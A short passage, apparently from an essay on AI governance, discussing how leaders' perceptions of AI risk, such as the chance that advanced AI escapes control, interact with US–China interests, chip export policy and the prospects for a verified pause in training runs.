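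But interests can't explain everything, because leaders have to work out what their interests are. Trump and Xi will each see an advantage in moving faster if they think advanced AI will remain under control, but in a limit that binds both if they think it may escape. Scientists' warnings can change leaders' view of the risk even if the balance of power stays the same, as research on nuclear winter seems to have done for Mikhail Gorbachev.

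People can also hold frames that are in tension. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) points out that slowing AI development would require China's cooperation, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. Wanting both may be coherent, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a proposed slowdown was meant to make everyone safer or to preserve an American lead.

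To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which a government accepted a burdensome limit after hearing new evidence of danger, while its relative power and commercial interests stayed the same. A leading country would come close to providing one if it paused its most advanced training runs and let its rival verify the pause, but neither the United States nor China has done this.
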